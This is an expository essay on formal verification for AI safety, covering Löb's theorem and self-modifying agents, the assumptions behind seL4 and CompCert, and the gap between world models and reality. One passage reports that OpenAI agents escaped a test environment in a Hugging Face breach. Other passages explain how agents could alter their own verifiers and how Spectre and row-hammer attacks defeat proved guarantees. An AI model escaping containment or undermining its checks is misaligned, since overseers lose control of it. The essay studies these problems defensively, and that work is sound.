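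Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to build their agent in Botworld, a simulated grid that Nate Soares and Fallenstein had published in 2014. Robots in Botworld can inspect, build, destroy and reprogram one another. The task was to construct a robot that could rewrite itself into another provably safe robot with the same architecture, where "safe" might mean that a particular robot survives. Botworld suits this task because a robot's program is part of the grid, so a robot can alter its own verifier in the same way as anything else. A proof submitted to Lean cannot alter the kernel, at least when Lean works as intended.

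### The step that fails

In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own. An agent that could work out each of its successor's moves in advance could check them one by one, but it would then have little need for the successor.

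So it needs a general argument. Suppose the tank's controller proposes to install a better controller, which reasons in the same theory T and also acts only on proofs of safety. Let Safe(a) mean that action a keeps the tank within its limit. The old controller would try to prove the new one safe as follows.

```
1. The new controller does a only if T proves Safe(a).    (from its code)
2. If T proves Safe(a), then Safe(a).                     (?)
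3. So everything the new controller does is safe.         (from 1 and 2)
```

Line 1 is a fact about a program, which T can prove. Line 2 looks harmless, since the old controller already acts on T's proofs and seems committed to their being right. But the old controller's own rule requires a proof of line 3 *in T*, and therefore a proof of line 2 in T. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is almost never possible. His theorem applies to any theory T that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

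> If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Add to T the axiom that φ is false. The enlarged theory can prove that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. It can also prove that if T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T produces no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This can happen only if T already proves φ.

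For the controller, this means T can prove line 2 for an action only if T already proves that the action is safe. If T proved line 2 for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including adding 50 litres to a tank that already contains 90. Since T also proves that 90 + 50 is more than 100, T would be inconsistent and would prove every statement, so an agent that accepted its successor on these grounds would have a gate that lets every action through.

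Line 2 is still true if the axioms of T are true, because everything T proves is then true. An outside observer may be quite confident of this, but by Löb's theorem the agent cannot derive it from T. If the new controller's code simply tests whether u ≤ 8 and never consults a proof, the old controller can show by ordinary arithmetic that the new one is safe. The problem arises when the successor may act on any proof it can find in a theory as strong as its predecessor's.

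### Counting down from T3

One way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be a base theory. T1 is T0 plus the axiom "if T0 proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. T2 extends T1 in the same way, and T3 extends T2. Each theory after T0 can supply line 2 for the theory just below it.

| Agent reasons in | What it can prove | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | Whatever T2 proves is true | One that uses T2 |
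| T2 | Whatever T1 proves is true | One that uses T1 |
| T1 | Whatever T0 proves is true | One that uses T0 |
| T0 | Nothing of this kind | None of the same design |

The agent that uses T3 does not have to check every agent below it in the table. The T2 agent must prove that building the T1 agent is safe before doing so, as with any other action, and the T3 agent can rely on T2's proofs being right.

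The agent at the bottom is still safe and can go on filling the tank for years, but it cannot approve another proof-using agent to replace it. Kumar and Fallenstein list this "descending trust" as a partial solution and start their example at T100. An agent that began there and replaced itself every night would run out of theories in a little over three months. Each version would also have a weaker logic than the one before, which fits poorly with the aim of self-improvement.

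Starting at a higher level only delays the end of the chain of successors. Fallenstein and Kumar recount that Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied sequences of theories that continue past every finite level, using infinite ordinal numbers to label the later theories. But an agent at an infinite level still has to choose a lower one for its successor, and every descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps.

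### What model polymorphism changes

Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system has to satisfy a safety property, such as never overwriting a certain file, but it can also replace itself with an updated version. The simplest safe design requires a proof that each update behaves safely until the next replacement. It also compares the code to check that the update either leaves the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged or removes it. The designers have to establish only once that the checker is sound and that the theorems of its logic are true, and the system can then go through any number of updates.

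The difficult case is an update that may also change the replacement mechanism. Each version then has to prove that the next version as a whole is safe, and the system needs a form of line 2 that it can use repeatedly.

To obtain line 2 even once, Fallenstein and Kumar formalised HOL, the logic of the HOL provers, inside the prover HOL4. They call the copy "inner HOL" and the logic they work in "outer HOL". A soundness theorem from earlier work shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every mathematical structure in which inner HOL's axioms hold. They then wrote a program that builds a particular model and proves that statements mean the same inside it as outside. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model, and therefore φ is true.

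Gödel's theorem prevents HOL from proving that a collection of objects large enough for the model exists, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume one. They use a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size that cannot be reached by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by uniting a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists routinely study this assumption, but the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, do not prove it.

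With this assumption, outer HOL can prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ" even for a false φ. Löb's theorem does not forbid this because the outer theory has an axiom that the inner one lacks. The method works only once, because a proof in inner HOL may not itself assume the inaccessible cardinal. The two logics are therefore related in the same way as T1 and T0. With n + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals assumed in outer HOL, one can rely on inner proofs that assume n of them, but the number still drops by one at each step.

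Model polymorphism keeps the countdown out of the agent's code. Write LCA(t) for the assumption that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals ("LCA" for large-cardinal assumption), and Safe(t, v) for "version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". Before installing v, every version of the operating system demands an HOL proof of the same statement:

> For every t: if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).

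Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem says what such a proof is worth to someone outside:

> If HOL proves that statement about v, then for every t: if LCA(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

The original system is safe for three updates if the next version it installs is safe for two. Before installing that version, it required a proof that the version is safe for two updates if LCA(2) holds. By the theorem, if LCA(3) holds, the next version is in fact safe for two updates. Each handover uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover, so the number of cardinals needed always matches the number of updates left. Nobody has to choose t when writing the system, and the thousandth version requires the same proof as the first.

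A reply in *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* argues that, in a closely related technique, no version of the agent need ever notice that its number has run out. The number is a variable called κ, and the agent never discovers anything about its value.

Anyone who wants to conclude that the operating system stays safe through any number of updates has to assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this follows if there is a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. That is a much stronger assumption than a single inaccessible cardinal, but it is still respectable in set theory, and the operator of a power grid faces more serious risks than its being false.

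The engineering was also hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Fallenstein wanted an implementation because theory alone might mislead researchers about where the practical difficulties lie. One difficulty appeared immediately in HOL's treatment of polymorphism, the feature that lets a single definition apply to many types of object.

By 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had formalised Botworld and designed the agent, but had only partly proved the suggester-verifier program correct. The suggester's proofs had to include an internal copy of Botworld, a definition of utility and the machinery for model polymorphism, and their tools' running time grew faster than the number of definitions. They also had to splice the suggester's code into the agent by hand, because running a program supplied as data, with a formal guarantee, was still a research problem. They thought the self-improving robot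 looked possible but would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it relied on.

### Why provers escape the problem

Gödel's limit also applies when developers use a theorem prover to verify itself. In 2006 John Harrison used his own prover, HOL Light, to prove its core logic consistent in two ways. In one proof, he removed the axiom of infinity from the logic he was checking. In the other, he kept that axiom and added a new one to the logic he was using, which gave him a larger universe of sets. Both times, the logic he used was stronger than the logic he was checking. Fallenstein and Kumar built on his formalisation.

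The MetaCoq project did something similar for Rocq. In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau and colleagues used Rocq to verify a type checker for most of its core language. They assumed as an axiom that every computation in this language terminates, which is strong enough to imply consistency. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, extends the guarantee down to machine code. Its soundness theorem, proved in HOL4, assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists.

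None of these provers has to approve its own replacement. A person reads the soundness theorem, decides whether the extra assumption is acceptable and installs the new program, so the person supplies line 2. Lean's developers didn't need a soundness theorem to replace the kernel that had accepted the Collatz disproof. Requiring the old kernel to approve the new one first would have gained them nothing, because a kernel that accepts a proof of False will accept a proof that any replacement is sound.

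Milawa, another prover, can replace its own checker. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, it switches to a new checker when it receives a proof that the old one could prove everything the new one can. This avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, because the proof only compares what the two checkers can prove and doesn't claim that provable statements are true. A user who trusted the original checker can therefore trust its successors through any number of replacements. A new checker can accept shorter proofs or work faster, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

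An agent could use the same trick. Suppose the owners of the water tank accept that T's theorems about the tank are true. They could let the controller install any successor that provably acts only when T can prove the action safe. The controller would not have to prove that the tank will stay below 100 litres after the handover, because the owners already accept that any action T proves safe is safe. The successor might find proofs much faster, which is most of what people want from a smarter controller. Only a change to T itself would need the owners' approval.

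Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, has built a small system along these lines. It is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level's rules are data that programs on the level below can request changes to. A gate between levels accepts a change only with a Lean-checked proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning that existing programs keep their results. In one example, a program redefines what happens when a number is used as a function, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24. The gate allows this because `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result. A gate's own rules can be changed only through the gate one level up. Lean's kernel is outside the tower, so the proof checker stays fixed even when a gate's rules change. Amin leaves open the theory of repeated reflection and the question of which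 systems cannot have this kind of gate at all.

### From Botworld to real actions

Löb's theorem is not a serious obstacle for most of the gates that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. An agent that controls a tank does not need authority to rewrite the program that checks its certificates. It can create other agents freely if their actions have to pass the same gate. The theorem matters when a successor will act outside the gate, or when nobody is left to install a new gate. MIRI's researchers studied these extreme cases because they were thinking about machines that might improve themselves far beyond human intelligence.

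Where the obstacle does matter, model polymorphism resolves a question about logic but not the physical questions. The Botworld agent would reason about an exact internal copy of its world, which its designers can supply because they wrote Botworld's rules. The operating system's safety property concerns a file, and programs also have exact meanings. But if the tank's model underestimates the rain, every successor can prove its actions safe in the model and inherit the same mistake.

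These designs handle probability poorly. The tiling rule requires a proof that an action achieves the goal, so unless the goal is itself a statement about probabilities, the rule forbids actions that will very probably work. Even with such a goal, the agent cannot use its suspicion that a statement is provable until it finds the proof. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, treats this kind of uncertainty as a separate research problem. Kumar and Fallenstein wanted future designs to support "non-proof-based reasoning", including logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

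Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle from Löb's theorem, which is about proof, does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to turn his observation into tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that an earlier decision-maker trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later one. In their simplest theorem, an agent chooses its whole policy, covering every situation it might face, in one calculation. If the value of a policy depends only on outward behaviour, the agent has nothing to gain by modifying itself, because it could choose a policy that produces the same behaviour without the modification.

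Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since one calculation decides everything and no version of the agent has to rely on another. So they also consider an agent that decides one action at a time. Suppose it has to press a green or red button on two occasions, without remembering on either what it did on the other. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now and earn only $5, so it would have good reason to modify itself.

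Their theorem for this second agent assumes that no such traps exist. They admit that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems are far from yielding significant practical advice.

Even a finished theorem of this sort would not do a gate's job, because it would show only that the agent, judging by its own probabilities, would not choose to change. An agent with mistaken beliefs about rain could satisfy the theorem and still flood the building. The kernel's guarantee held whatever the proposer believed, and the probabilistic version gives that up to avoid Löb's theorem.

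Kumar and Fallenstein told an audience at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI that proofs about AI systems were still premature, because nobody knew what to specify. They saw reflective reasoning as the one area where formal methods could already be useful. For other areas, they suggested learning from seL4, a small, verified operating-system kernel. Its developers had used an argument about the system's architecture to reduce security to a problem they could solve with ordinary program verification.

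## What the proofs of seL4 and CompCert assume

Verified software is an intermediate case between a theorem and an agent acting in the world. Engineers can prove things about a program much as mathematicians prove things about numbers, but the program runs on a machine that can overheat, and a proof can't guarantee that the machine behaves as its manual describes. Engineers have used and attacked a few verified programs for more than fifteen years, which gives some evidence of where such proofs fall short.

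Every such proof has an assumption boundary, which separates what it establishes from what it assumes. The water tank proof establishes the arithmetic and assumes the 2-litre limit on rain.

### How the seL4 proof works

seL4 is a microkernel, a deliberately small core for an operating system. ("Kernel" here means the code that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, and has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) Privileged code has unlimited access to the hardware, so one bug in it can damage everything else on the machine. A microkernel therefore leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. seL4 consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

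*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) uses Isabelle to prove that the kernel's C code meets its specification. It describes the system three times, in increasing detail.

| Description | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | What each system call does |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, translated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | The data structures and algorithms |
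| Implementation | 8,700 lines of C | The program that runs |

They then proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it does nothing the higher one forbids. Refinement is transitive, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

To prove a refinement, they chose a relation R that matches states of the detailed system with states of the abstract one, and showed that no single step can break the match:

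> If R matches s with σ, and the detailed system can move from s to s′, then the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ that R matches with s′.

Suppose a specification allows a request for memory to return any free block, and the C code always returns the free block with the lowest address. Each step of the C code then matches a step the specification allows. If the C code could return a block already in use, no allowed step would match, and the proof would fail.

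Klein and colleagues modelled a user program as something that may change any memory it has access to, in any way, at any time. The theorem therefore covers every program that runs on seL4, including a hostile one. User programs take the place that proposed proofs have in the "for every π" of the theorem prover kernel's soundness condition. As long as the assumptions hold, no program can make seL4 crash, loop forever or overrun a buffer.

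Designing and coding seL4 took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. It came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle.

Student projects and a port to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed 144 more. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification. For example, the interrupt controller on ARM processors returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one line of the code compared the result with the wrong value.

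A proof of refinement can't show that the specification is right. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might call seL4 exactly as buggy as its specification. They answer that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can analyse it more easily. The team later proved that the specification enforces integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (a program can't learn data without permission).

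Even so, seL4's specification is much harder to read than a typical mathematical statement. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

### Treating the compiler as a proposer

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, which a compiler then translates into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor executes. seL4's developers used GCC, which had not been proved correct, so a bug in GCC could have produced a binary without the properties they had proved for the C code.

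In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), Klein, Andronick and colleagues removed most of this risk without verifying GCC. Their tool takes the finished binary and works out what each function does, using a formal model of the ARM processor's instructions. It converts this description and the meaning of the original C function into a common form, and two automatic solvers try to prove that they match. GCC now acts as a proposer and can use any optimisation, because the tool checks each result.

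At a moderate optimisation setting, the tool matched every function in the original proof except those that access the hardware directly, which the team had already assumed correct. At the faster setting the team normally used, it matched only 214 of 266 functions. seL4 typically ran 15 to 25% slower at the moderate setting.

The tool is also less trustworthy than a small LCF-style kernel, because it relies on the two solvers and on code that translates between several formats. As Klein and colleagues describe the change, they used to assume that a whole compiler and linker worked correctly on seL4. Now they assume instead that the checking tool doesn't miss a mismatch, which is far easier to accept.

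### What remains on the list

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the remaining assumptions, and the table below compares them with progress since 2009. A translation lookaside buffer, or TLB, is a small store in the processor that remembers where recently used memory addresses lead.

| Assumption | Progress |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly | Replaced by the check on the binary, for ARMv7 and RISC-V processors |
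| About 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct | Still assumed, though other groups have verified similar code |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code start seL4 correctly | Still assumed, though the team verified the design of an earlier version |
| seL4 manages the caches and the TLB correctly | Still assumed; a formal model of the TLB is in progress |
| The hardware behaves as its formal model predicts | Still assumed |
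| No device overwrites memory it should leave alone | Still assumed |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak (confidentiality only) | Known to be false for timing; a proof about protection is in progress |

seL4's treatment of virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's data, is partly verified and partly assumed. The team verified how seL4 uses virtual memory to protect programs. But it also affects how seL4 reaches its own data, and for that the team worked out by hand which conditions had to hold. They proved those conditions, but Isabelle could not check whether they had missed one, and the seL4 paper says "you have to trust us" on this point.

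The assumption about devices is the most likely to affect people who build on seL4. Some devices, including many network cards, use direct memory access (DMA) to write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could cause such a card to overwrite seL4 itself. The proof therefore applies only if the machine has no such devices or somebody has made sure they behave correctly, which in practice means verifying their drivers. The confidentiality proof adds more conditions. For example, the system must disable every interrupt except the timer's, so drivers have to check their devices repeatedly for new events.

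Anyone can check a system against this list, but assumptions hidden inside a formal model are harder to check. In seL4's model, an interrupt that the software has switched off never arrives. Code to handle such interrupts would therefore never run, and an engineer might delete it. Klein and colleagues frequently saw these interrupts on one of their development boards. They learned about the problem from the board and could then fix the model.

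Murray and van Oorschot found another hidden assumption in an isolation proof for ARM processors. ARM's manual leaves some results "UNKNOWN", and these can differ from one moment to the next, but the model behind the proof represents them all by a single fixed value. One could therefore prove in the model that an instruction always returns the same unknown result, even though a real processor might not. Murray and van Oorschot think this does no harm to the isolation proof, but they had to examine a model of about 7,000 lines to find it.

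### Meltdown, Spectre and the missing clock

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attack on the processors in most computers. Both rely on the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data.

*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) explains how a cache can leak a secret. Two programs, T and S, take turns on a processor. S fills part of the cache with its own data and waits. If T then uses memory that shares the same part of the cache, S's data is pushed out. When S runs again, reading that data takes longer, which reveals which part of memory T used. S never reads T's memory, so ordinary memory protection doesn't stop the leak.

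Spectre makes such leaks much worse. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate it with a few lines of C:

```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) {
    r = a[i];
}
```

The test should prevent the program from reading past the end of the array `a`. But to save time, a modern processor predicts the result of the test and starts reading before the test finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the value but leaves traces in the cache. An attacker can choose an `i` that is too large, so that the processor reads a secret, and then recover the secret from those traces by timing memory accesses.

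Before 2018, an engineer could have built a reasonable model of this code and proved that it affects only the parts of the cache used by `i`, `r` and the array. The proof would have been valid, but its conclusion would have been false for real processors.

Neither Spectre nor Meltdown contradicted a theorem about seL4. Klein and colleagues had written in 2014 that their models contain no notion of time and very little about caches, so the confidentiality theorem did not cover timing channels. Spectre made this gap matter more because it turned timing channels into a practical way to steal passwords from a program that had no part in the attack. Until then, one could think of them as a slow way for two cooperating programs to exchange a few bits. Meltdown went further by letting ordinary programs on affected processors read privileged memory, which broke the assumption that the hardware enforces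 its own protection.

In Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis*, the seL4 group answered that it had been warning for years that processors do not properly divide caches and other shared resources between programs. The group then built a defence called time protection, in which seL4 gives each program its own section of the larger cache. When seL4 switches programs, it clears the smaller stores inside the processor and waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing.

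Researchers have tested the defence on several kinds of processor, but proving that it works has taken longer. The plan is to have the abstract specification record every memory address that seL4 touches on a program's behalf, and to prove that all of them belong to that program. Sison's slides from June 2026, more than eight years after Spectre, still show the proof as work in progress. The RISC-V version also needs hardware support, because software can't clear a store inside the processor unless the processor provides a way to do it.

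Row-hammer attacks exposed a different kind of gap. By repeatedly reading the same memory locations, a program can flip bits in neighbouring ones that it has no permission to change. Murray and van Oorschot point out that in formal models of computers, a memory cell normally changes only when something writes to it. In seL4's list of assumptions, this comes under "the hardware works correctly", which covers any unexpected physical behaviour but doesn't identify specific problems to look for.

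### A verified compiler meets random programs

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, takes the more ambitious route of proving the compiler itself correct. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes the main theorem, which the team proved in Rocq. In outline, it reads:

> If CompCert translates source program S into machine program C without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behaviour, then S allows every observable behaviour of C.

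"Observably" covers the program's input and output, and whether it finishes. An operation has undefined behaviour if the C standard places no requirements on what happens, as when a program reads past the end of an array. A compiler may translate a program that does this into anything, so the theorem has to exclude such programs.

In 2009, CompCert's proof covered the translation from a structured form of the program to assembly code. It did not cover the first stages of the front end, which turned the program's text into that form, or the assembler and linker that produce the final binary.

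seL4's developers tried CompCert as an alternative to checking GCC's output, and the verified microkernel, built with the verified compiler, crashed. Their instructions to the linker relied on habits of GCC that the C standard does not guarantee. The fix was easy, but a second difficulty was not. seL4 deliberately converts whole numbers into memory addresses, which the C standard does not define. CompCert translates this code as the developers want, but as they understand CompCert's theorem, it doesn't apply to such code. Isabelle's model of C allows the conversion, so the seL4 proof is fine with it. Each proof was correct on its own, but the two assumed slightly different versions of C, so nobody could join them into one guarantee.

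Compilers are easy to test on a large scale. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so that each has only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers and ran the outputs. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

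*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* notes that Csmith found bugs in CompCert too, but only in the unverified front end and none in the verified optimisation passes. The study used about six CPU-years to test CompCert, a figure the seL4 project quotes. Other compilers tend to have bugs in their optimisation passes, so this result is strong evidence that the proof made a difference. Csmith also tests for wrong results, which are exactly what the theorem rules out.

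One of the faults was in CompCert's back end, which could produce instructions containing numbers too large for the processor's instruction format when a program needed a great deal of memory at once. The formal model of the processor omitted this size limit, so the proof did not rule out such instructions. No wrong program resulted, but only because the assembler, which was unverified, rejected the code.

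*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines other places where an error could lead to wrong code, including the models of C and of the processor and the way CompCert calls external code. For some hard tasks, such as deciding which values to keep in the processor's registers, CompCert uses unverified code to propose a solution and a verified checker to test it. Rocq treats the unverified code as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. But real code can keep a hidden counter and return a different output the second time. A proof that relies on getting the same output twice would then be wrong about the running program, so the way the proposer is connected to the checker can still require some trust in the proposer.

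### Verified servers and a verified zip program

Proofs about networked systems depend on more of the outside world. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers keep shared data consistent. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network, the disk and the operating system. The rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. None were found in the distributed protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right and which the proofs covered. Like the tank's sensor and valve, the shim turns outside events into the symbols that the proof is about, and turns the program's decisions back into events.

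Those systems were the work of experts over several years. In 2026, by contrast, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about the result, called lean-zip. Lean's developers present it as a general-purpose AI working on its own. One of the main theorems, in simplified notation, covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data
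```

A later version replaces the fixed limit with one the caller sets. The theorem is useful, but it would also hold if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged. Other proofs in lean-zip cover the steps of the compression method, and the program passed zlib's test suite.

In April 2026 kirancodes had an agent running Claude fuzz a copy of lean-zip from which all theorems and documentation had been removed, in case the agent gave up after learning that the code "had no bugs". Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tested lean-zip on more than 105 million inputs. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on past attacks against zlib.

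It found no memory errors in the code compiled from Lean, but found a serious one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. It computed this sum in 64 bits, so results wrapped around to zero at 2⁶⁴, and an n of 2⁶⁴ − 1 gave 23. Given a specially made 156-byte zip file, the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read in as much data as the file contained, overwriting whatever came next in memory.

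The second fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of zip files. Each header gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the figure first. The fault did not contradict any proof, because nobody had written a theorem about this part of lean-zip.

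The missing check in lean-zip and the overflow in the runtime were separate faults, but they were connected because the unchecked figure in the header caused the overflow when it reached the runtime. A fix to the runtime on 14 April made an impossible request cause an out-of-memory error instead of overwriting memory (Lean, 2026).

This experiment is weaker evidence for the value of proofs than Csmith's. The fuzzing tools mostly looked for memory errors and crashes, and Lean prevents many memory errors in any program, with or without proofs. The agent called the code unusually safe and credited Lean's type system. lean-zip might have done just as well without its theorems. The experiment supports only the more limited conclusion that a good attacker had to go beneath or around the verified code to find anything.

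### Fine print or a shorter list of worries

In these cases, the testers found faults in front ends, runtimes, specifications, hardware models and the parts of the system that drivers handle, but almost none in what the proofs covered. Critics and defenders of verification both accept this but disagree about how much it matters.

Murray, who worked on seL4, and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print in an insurance policy. When people hear that a system is "proved secure", they tend to think it can withstand every attack. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's website explains why the proofs do not promise this. Its developers were less careful in a 2009 talk, in which Klein and colleagues advertised "0 bugs", with an asterisk leading to "conditions apply".

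The critics' more serious complaint is that nobody may be responsible for checking that the conditions hold. A customer can't tell whether a network card's driver satisfies the assumption about DMA, and an expert who proved a theorem about the microkernel may regard checking the driver as someone else's job. The conditions also limit how people can use the system, and a product that ignores them can still be called "verified".

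Defenders reply that unverified software has assumptions too, and far more of them. A fuzzed program is safe only if nobody gives it an input that triggers behavior the fuzzer did not reach, which is nearly impossible to ensure for any large program. Klein told a general audience in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so attackers and reviewers can focus on the rest. An earlier paper by Herley and van Oorschot makes the same point, that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions".

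The defenders have the stronger argument about engineering. Without the proof, seL4 would have had at least 144 more defects in code that can damage the whole machine, and nobody would have known where to look for them. The critics are right about the word "guarantee", and their point will matter more as proofs become easier to produce. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a fine-tuned language model with Isabelle's automatic tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. An earlier attempt with fine-tuned models had proved less than 10%. But people had already written the statements of those theorems, and proving them faster doesn't show that a processor matches its model.

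A gate for AI agents would also have a strong proved part and a weaker boundary, but the agent can sometimes act on the boundary itself. A false proof can't change the axioms of mathematics, but a program running on seL4 can make one of the assumptions of seL4's proof false by reading its own memory often enough to flip bits in memory it has no right to touch. The theorem covers every program that could run on the modeled machine, but a hostile program can try to make the real machine behave in ways the model doesn't allow.

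## Proofs about a world model and the world itself

A theorem about primes doesn't have to match anything outside its formal system, because "prime" means exactly what the definition in the file says. In the water tank's certificate, "next level" is supposed to represent the water level in a real tank, so the tank can overflow even if the proof is correct.

Suppose the tank holds 90 litres and the agent adds u litres. M(u) is the set of next levels that the world model allows, and R(u) is the set of next levels that can really occur.

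```
The certificate proves:      every level in M(u) is at most 100
The owners want:             every level in R(u) is at most 100
This would close the gap:    every level in R(u) is also in M(u)
```

With the model's limit of 2 litres of rain, M(8) runs from 98 to 100, and the gate accepts the certificate for 8 litres. But if real disturbances can reach 5 litres, R(8) runs from 98 to 103. The checker can't catch the error because R(u) isn't part of what it checks. The third line requires the model to be a sound overapproximation. That is a claim about rain and plumbing, which people have to establish by other means.

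### What a safety proof depends on

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) names four conditions that must all hold for an accepted safety proof to make a deployed system safe. The proof itself does not establish any of them.

| Condition | What happens if it fails | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier is sound | The gate accepts something that is not a proof | The checking program accepts "90 + 9 + 2 ≤ 100" |
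| The theory is consistent | A provable statement may be false | The axioms prove that 101 ≤ 100 |
| The definitions are adequate | The proved statement is true but isn't what people mean by "safe" | The limit covers the volume of water, but the owners also want it clean |
| The link between model and deployed system is adequate | The model is safe and the real system is not | More than 2 litres of rain can fall |

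Mathematicians also need a sound verifier, a consistent theory and adequate definitions. The Lean bugs of summer 2026 were failures of the verifier, and Buzzard's question about whether a file contains the right statement concerns the definitions. Consistency is the least worrying of the three, because a consistent theory with basic arithmetic cannot prove a false safety claim about a program. If the claim is false, some run of the program ends badly, and the theory can prove each step of that run, including the bad ending. If the theory also proved the program safe, it would be inconsistent.

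Only the link between the model and the deployed system, which Kang and Kim call the schema, has no counterpart in mathematics. The schema specifies what each symbol in the model represents, for instance that w covers all the water that enters the tank other than through the inlet. A proof about the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann Hypothesis, needs no such link, "because ζ is not deployed anywhere". The schema is a definition inside the formal system, so no derivation can show that it is wrong, and somebody has to check it by comparing the model with the deployed system.

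Somebody also has to repeat the comparison for each new system. Every proof in Lean relies on the same axioms and kernel, so checking the kernel benefits all of them, but checking the rainfall for one tank doesn't help verify the tank next door. An adversary, if there is one, also tests the link between the model and the world. Kang and Kim put the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in this category because OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that could do more than its testers had modelled. seL4's developers still make assumptions of the same kind about hardware, devices and timing.

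### The case against trusting the model

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody will soon make the link between a world model and the world strong enough for the AI threats that matter most. He objects that proofs about the world are proofs about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". He points to self-driving cars, whose makers have a lot of money at stake and still offer no proof that the cars won't crash. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is partly a reply to Dickson and quotes him at length.

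Accurate laws of nature would not be enough either, because a prediction also requires knowing the present state of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics, so modellers would have to infer them from data. Dickson thinks this problem deserves more than a footnote, because establishing such facts is often the most expensive part of building a model.

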